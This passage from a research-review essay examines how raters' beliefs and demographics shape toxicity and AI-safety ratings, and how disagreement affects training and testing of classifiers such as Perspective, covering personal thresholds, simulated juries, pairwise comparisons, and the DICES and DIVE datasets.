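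### Beliefs matter more than race

A rater's identity may also stand in for their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured raters' beliefs as well as their race, gender and politics. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, and completed questionnaires on subjects such as free speech and racial inequality.

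The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51). Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly by race. Racist beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variance in people's offensiveness ratings, and race accounts for about 1 percent.

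The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of raters' beliefs, because the questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and some of the posts express much the same views. Someone who agrees with a statement in a questionnaire is unlikely to object to it in a post. In a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters, Sap and colleagues accounted for repeated ratings by the same person and still found that people with stronger racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. They also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people with strong racist beliefs better than those of other raters.

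These results weaken the case for using a rater's identity as a substitute for understanding or experience. African American raters will have different beliefs about race and offensive speech, and many people in a control pool may object to the same comments.

### Can demographics predict a rating?

If identity strongly shaped ratings, a model given a rater's demographics should predict that person's ratings better. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five datasets with 147,297 ratings of qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. They trained a language model to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a unique rater ID, or both.

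Demographics helped when the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, but each rater's identification number helped much more, and adding demographics to it made little difference. For new raters, demographics barely helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains for familiar raters came mainly from those with a unique combination of characteristics, which identified them individually, so the model had learned about individuals and very little about groups.

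Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report more favorable results in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model sends each prediction through specialized subnetworks that depend partly on the rater's demographics. On a dataset of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, it had a lower average error than every competing model in all demographic groups. But it didn't outperform the others on every dataset. It also learned a profile of each rater, so some of its advantage may come from recognizing people it had seen before. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a 2021 survey of 17,280 people, found a larger identity effect, with LGBTQ+ identification multiplying the odds of a toxic rating by 1.64, holding other factors constant.

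Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, help explain the mixed results. Across three datasets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in ratings of the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more or less often than two from different groups. Demographics nevertheless improved predictions for whole groups more clearly than predictions for individuals. Averaging many people's ratings cancels out individual quirks but preserves any tendency the group shares.

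Pools of five raters can reveal a pattern across thousands of comments, but they can't reliably identify which comments two groups of raters disagree on. Suppose half of all LGBTQ raters would call a comment toxic, compared with a fifth of control raters. The true gap is 30 percentage points, but with five raters from each group, its standard error is about 29 points. With 50 from each group, the standard error falls to about 9 points.

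Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for such patterns while accounting for both strict raters and unusually offensive texts. In two datasets where they analyzed all the ratings, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that accounting for each rater's strictness may have removed them. Their method is cautious and may miss small effects, but they did find some that depended on both the rater and the text. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', and in a third dataset women gave higher toxicity ratings to texts with slurs related to prostitution. For comments with slurs aimed at women, they recommend collecting ratings from many women with different backgrounds.

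## What should a classifier learn, and how should it be tested, when raters disagree?

Even with many ratings from the people a comment concerns, a developer has to decide what a classifier should learn from them. Suppose nine in ten members of one group would call a comment toxic, but only one in ten other people would. If half the raters belong to the group, the fraction who call the comment toxic is 0.5, which doesn't reflect the clear majority opinion on either side. If only a fifth of the raters belong to it, the fraction drops to 0.26 and the majority label becomes "not toxic", even though opinions within each group are the same.

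Small panels make this worse. If a fifth of raters belong to the group, a random panel of ten has an 11 percent chance of including none of its members, and a panel of three has a 51 percent chance.

The table compares five approaches, assuming that a fifth of the raters belong to the group.

| Approach | Result for this comment | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Not toxic | The larger side should decide | Loses the minority's objections |
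| Rater fraction | 0.26 | Raters resemble readers and should count equally | Can't distinguish a split between groups from scattered objections |
| Separate predictions for groups | 0.9 and 0.1 | Members of a group largely agree | Needs many raters per group, and someone must choose between the predictions |
| Threshold for each user | Score of 0.26, with the comment hidden from users who set a lower threshold | People differ in tolerance but would rank comments in the same order | Needs answers from every user |
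| Pairwise comparison | A place in a ranking | One ranking makes sense for everyone | Needs many comparisons and gives no natural cut-off |

Only the separate predictions describe both groups accurately. Goyal and colleagues came close to this approach when they trained a classifier on each of their three rater pools, but each pool had only five raters per comment. *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used at least 50 women and 50 men per comment as its benchmark, but for only 120 comments. With 50 raters per pool, Goyal's 2022 experiment would have needed 3.8 million ratings for its 25,500 comments, ten times as many as the team collected.

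Duan and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, asking people to estimate what percentage of women or men would call a comment toxic. When all ratings cost the same, these guesses were often less accurate than ratings from members of the group because they were more biased, though they varied less. They were worthwhile when group members were expensive to recruit and the budget was small. Combining many guesses with a few direct ratings to correct the bias worked best.

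### A threshold for each user

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the 2021 survey by Deepak Kumar and colleagues at Stanford, Google and the University of Illinois, tested whether users would be better served by choosing their own threshold. The team asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate about 20 comments each, drawn from 107,620 comments on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic" and said whether they would personally want to see it.

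Only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above were toxic by the participants' median rating. This is partly because the cut-off was strict, with a median of "slightly toxic" counted as not toxic. Swearing also explains some of the gap. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that Perspective rated much more harshly than participants did, and most contained profanity that participants didn't mind. For example, Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, while every participant rated it not at all toxic.

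To test thresholds, the team imagined a filter that hides every comment scoring above a certain value, and compared its decisions with what people said they wanted to see. It chose the threshold with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here precision (*P*) is the share of hidden comments that people wanted hidden, and recall (*R*) is the share of unwanted comments that the filter hid. With the best single threshold for everyone, the filter was right 37 percent of the time. When the team instead chose a threshold for each person, average accuracy rose to 68 percent, a gain of 31 percentage points, which the paper reports as an 86 percent increase.

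The increase looks large partly because the starting point is low. With the shared threshold, precision was 0.35, so people were willing to see about two of every three comments it hid. The survey's figures imply that a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 60 percent of the time. The shared threshold did worse because the team had chosen it for its F1 score, which rewards catching unwanted comments even when that causes many false alarms.

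The personal thresholds also had an unfair advantage, because the team tested each one on the same 20 or so answers used to choose it. If someone answered by tossing a coin, the threshold that best fit 20 of their answers would match about 65 percent of them on average, but only 50 percent of their future answers. The survey therefore doesn't show how well a personal threshold would work on comments the user hasn't rated yet.

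### Individuals or groups?

Kumar and colleagues also chose thresholds for demographic groups. They report a 22 percent improvement in accuracy in their introduction, but their detailed results range from a 2.7 percent drop for race to a 20.6 percent gain for age. Thresholds based on politics or LGBTQ+ status made no difference. The larger 86 percent gain from personal thresholds suggests that people within a group differ a great deal. However, the comparison isn't fair, because a threshold fitted to one person's 20 answers can match the quirks of those answers more closely than a threshold fitted to a group's thousands of answers.

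In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison using the same survey data. They trained models to predict each person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4, then tested them on 5,000 unseen comments. A model that made one prediction for everyone was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about the rater's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's individual identity reduced it to 0.61. Group information therefore accounted for about a third of the total improvement. Even that may overstate its contribution, because combinations of the seven characteristics can single out individuals, as they did in Orlikowski and colleagues' study.

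The shared model was still less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Predictions for individual raters reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and colleagues used the individual predictions to build simulated juries. A developer decides how many of 12 seats should go to people with particular characteristics, and the system fills the seats with matching raters from the survey. It predicts each juror's rating, combines the ratings into a verdict, and repeats the process with other matching jurors. When 18 moderators from online communities designed juries, the share of non-white people was 2.9 times that in the survey, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times that in the survey. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the classifications.

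A jury makes explicit whose opinions count, which a rater fraction doesn't, and lets the person who assigns the seats decide. The jurors never see the comment, so the verdict is only as good as the predictions of what they would have said.

### One forum, one decision

Personal thresholds make sense for a private filter, such as Jigsaw's Tune, but are less suited to a shared forum. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that a commenting platform must ultimately decide whether to remove a comment. If each user filters separately, someone can avoid reading an insult aimed at them while everyone else still sees it. People may also reply to comments that others can't see, which makes the conversation harder to follow.

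When participants in the 2021 survey didn't want to see a comment, about 70 percent of the time they also thought it shouldn't be allowed online. A personal filter can't satisfy them, because other people can still see the comment. But 30 percent of participants would never remove any comment, so a forum can't satisfy everybody either.

Changing the threshold also doesn't change the order in which Perspective ranks comments. Someone who tolerates swearing but objects to quiet bigotry may find that every threshold either hides harmless swearing or lets the bigotry through, and would then need a score that ranks comments differently.

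Platforms could also use predicted disagreement to decide which comments need more human attention. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that sends comments likely to divide moderators to a panel. On the 2021 survey data, the system predicted with 70 percent accuracy whether raters would disagree when it used only the text, and with 73 percent accuracy when it also used information about the raters. It still makes many mistakes, but they are less serious than mistakes in automatic removal because they mostly mean that too many or too few people review a comment.

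### Which comment is worse?

Raters with different thresholds may still agree on which of two comments is more toxic. Aroyo and colleagues proposed in 2019 that ranking comments could therefore produce better agreement than rating them one at a time. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues developed the idea in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023), using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players.

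Each comparison works like a chess game, which the more toxic comment wins. If comments A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected probability that a rater picks A is

*E*ₐ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

After the comparison, A's rating changes by *k*(*S*ₐ − *E*ₐ), where *S*ₐ is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if they picked B, and *k* sets the size of the adjustment. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A is 400 points ahead, raters are expected to pick it 91 percent of the time, so *E*ₐ is 0.91. With *k* set to 32, A loses 29 points and B gains 29 if the rater picks B. If the rater picks A, A gains only 3 points and B loses 3.

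Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested comparisons against majority labels, based on three votes per comment, in a simulation with 512 comments and 100 raters. The advantage of comparisons grew as the raters' thresholds varied more. When raters instead differed in how toxic they found each comment, the two methods did equally well for the same number of tasks, and comparisons did better only with more tasks. The simulation didn't include rater fractions, so it doesn't show whether comparisons would outperform them.

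The number of comparisons needed is manageable but grows faster than the dataset. To keep accuracy constant, it must rise in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of comments. Going from 1,000 comments to two million would multiply the number of comparisons by about 4,200 and the number of ordinary ratings by 2,000.

Comparisons also don't resolve the hardest disagreements. The method assumes that the average opinion is meaningful, so a comment that one group finds vile and another finds harmless can end up in the middle of the ranking. If most raters share a prejudice, the ranking will reflect it, though majority voting made such bias worse in the simulation. A ranking also doesn't show where toxicity begins. Narimanzadeh and colleagues put the boundary at the average rating, which suited a simulation in which about half the comments were toxic. In Civil Comments, where 8 percent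 of comments are toxic, that boundary would label many harmless comments toxic.

### How certain is a rater fraction?

Disagreement also makes testing difficult, because the labels used to judge a classifier are estimates. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, the 95 percent interval for the share of all raters who would do so runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) report in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* that the number of raters per comment in Jigsaw's data ranges from 3 to 4,936. If two of three raters call a comment toxic, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. With 4,936 raters, a fraction of 0.7 would be accurate to within about 0.01.

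Turning fractions into yes-or-no labels makes the uncertainty harder to see. If 40 percent of all raters would object to a comment, the correct majority label is "not toxic", but a panel of three will label it toxic 35 percent of the time. When that happens, a classifier that correctly predicts "not toxic" is marked wrong.

Wulczyn and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2017 by comparing their classifier with pools of raters. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues asked how well a classifier's decisions match the opinions of individuals. They first had to separate stable opinions from slips, so they estimated how often people contradict themselves, using 100,696 ratings in Jigsaw's data in which the same person judged the same comment again. For a comment that six of ten raters called toxic, they estimated that 54 percent of the ratings were stable "toxic" opinions, 28 percent were stable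 "not toxic" opinions, and 18 percent didn't reflect the rater's usual view.

The team then tested a popular type of model from one of Jigsaw's competitions. Its AUC was 0.973 against a single label per comment, but only 0.726 against the estimated opinions of individual raters. Even a model that predicted every majority label correctly would reach 0.73, because some people disagree with the majority on most disputed comments.

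Gordon, Zhou and colleagues call this the highest score any classifier could achieve, but for AUC that is true only of a model that answers yes or no. A model that ranked comments by the fraction of raters who found them toxic could score higher, because it would place a comment that offends 40 percent of people above one that offends nobody. The lower figure is still relevant to a forum that must either keep or remove each comment, since no improvement in the model can satisfy people who disagree about the same comment.

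### Comparing two classifiers

Uncertain labels matter most when two classifiers have similar scores, because different raters might have reversed the classifiers' ranking. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) examined how many ratings a test needs to identify the better model. Chris Welty had defended rater disagreement alongside Aroyo a decade earlier.

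The team created pairs of artificial models from real ratings. One model reproduced the raters' answers, and the other gave the same answers with 30 percent changed at random, so the team knew which was better. It then calculated how many ratings were needed for a statistically significant result, meaning a difference this large would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the models were equally good.

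Many such tests treat ratings by the same person as independent, which can lead researchers to find a difference on too little evidence. On the 2021 survey data, a test that assumed independence needed 500 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy. When the team kept each batch of 20 comments together with the people who rated it, the test needed 2,500. For average error, the requirement rose from 500 to 1,000. The sizes of these increases are approximate because the team tried only certain totals.

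The best way to distribute ratings across test comments depends on what the classifier is supposed to predict. On the survey data, the most efficient design for measuring accuracy against the most common answer used one rating per comment and as many comments as possible. The most efficient design for measuring average error, which compares the full spread of answers, used 20 raters per comment, and the usual three to five are too few for this purpose. A developer who trains a classifier on the fraction of raters who gave each answer therefore needs a different test set from one who cares only about the majority.

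### From toxic comments to AI safety

Google researchers extended these questions to the safety of generative AI, where people also disagree about what is harmful. In one part of DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations with AI systems. With that many raters, if 70 percent give a conversation a particular label, the 95 percent interval for that share is about 62 to 78 percent. Because everyone rated the same conversations, researchers can also compare strict and lenient raters directly. The drawback is that this part covers a small range of material, since the same 43,050 ratings could have covered 8,610 conversations with five raters each.

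Pandita and colleagues found that even this dataset can make results look more certain than they are. In a test with 5,000 ratings, the estimated probability of such a difference in accuracy arising by chance rose from 1.9 percent to 4.5 percent when they accounted for the same people rating many conversations.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues extended the approach to images in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs, each made up of a written prompt and the image an AI model generated from it. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, each defined by a combination of gender, age and ethnicity, so that 20 to 30 of the groups rated each pair. Raters said how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

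The agreement coefficient was only 0.24, so a single safety label would be a poor summary of these images. The figure doesn't show how much people disagree about AI images in general, because the team deliberately favored pairs that had divided an earlier set of trained raters.

Differences between groups were modest. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. When raters judged harm to others, the figures fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

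Combining demographic characteristics revealed somewhat clearer differences between groups. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 indicates a shared perspective. Black raters overall scored 1.12, while those aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39. But among the combinations of age and ethnicity, only the results for the two younger groups of Black raters remained significant after correction for the number of groups tested. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but these differences don't support so strong a claim.

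### Perspective as a measuring instrument

The same problems affected research that relied on Perspective, because any flaw in its scores became part of the results. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussions and 29 to filter training data.

Jigsaw failed to document who rated the comments used to train Perspective. Researchers could measure, for example, that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to African American English, but they couldn't establish whether this came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

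The scores also don't correspond to a real-world probability. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted them using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance of toxicity in such a dataset, it would mean a chance of about 17 percent on a forum where only 8 percent of comments are toxic. Researchers nevertheless turned scores into yes-or-no labels with cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting which one they used.

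Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving researchers continued access to earlier versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49 percent in the number labeled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. The models had not changed, so researchers who compared old scores with new ones could have mistaken an update to Perspective for progress in making models safer.

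The problem is more serious when developers use Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to evaluate the model. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless comments by gay writers, the filter removes them and the model learns less about how those writers use language. Perspective then scores the model well for avoiding such language. A test with separate human ratings could reveal this mistake, which Perspective can't detect in its own scores.

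Hartmann and colleagues also say Jigsaw was unusually open for a commercial provider. It published datasets, documentation and its own finding that Perspective scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, then held a public competition to address the problem. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues could measure how often raters contradict themselves only because Jigsaw had released individual ratings. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than competitors that outsiders cannot inspect. They note that Perspective outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, though it still did poorly.

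Perspective will close at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare future classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones. The release contains scores and record identifiers, so it doesn't show who the original raters were or how they disagreed. The review asks Jigsaw to publish the models and rating guidelines as well.
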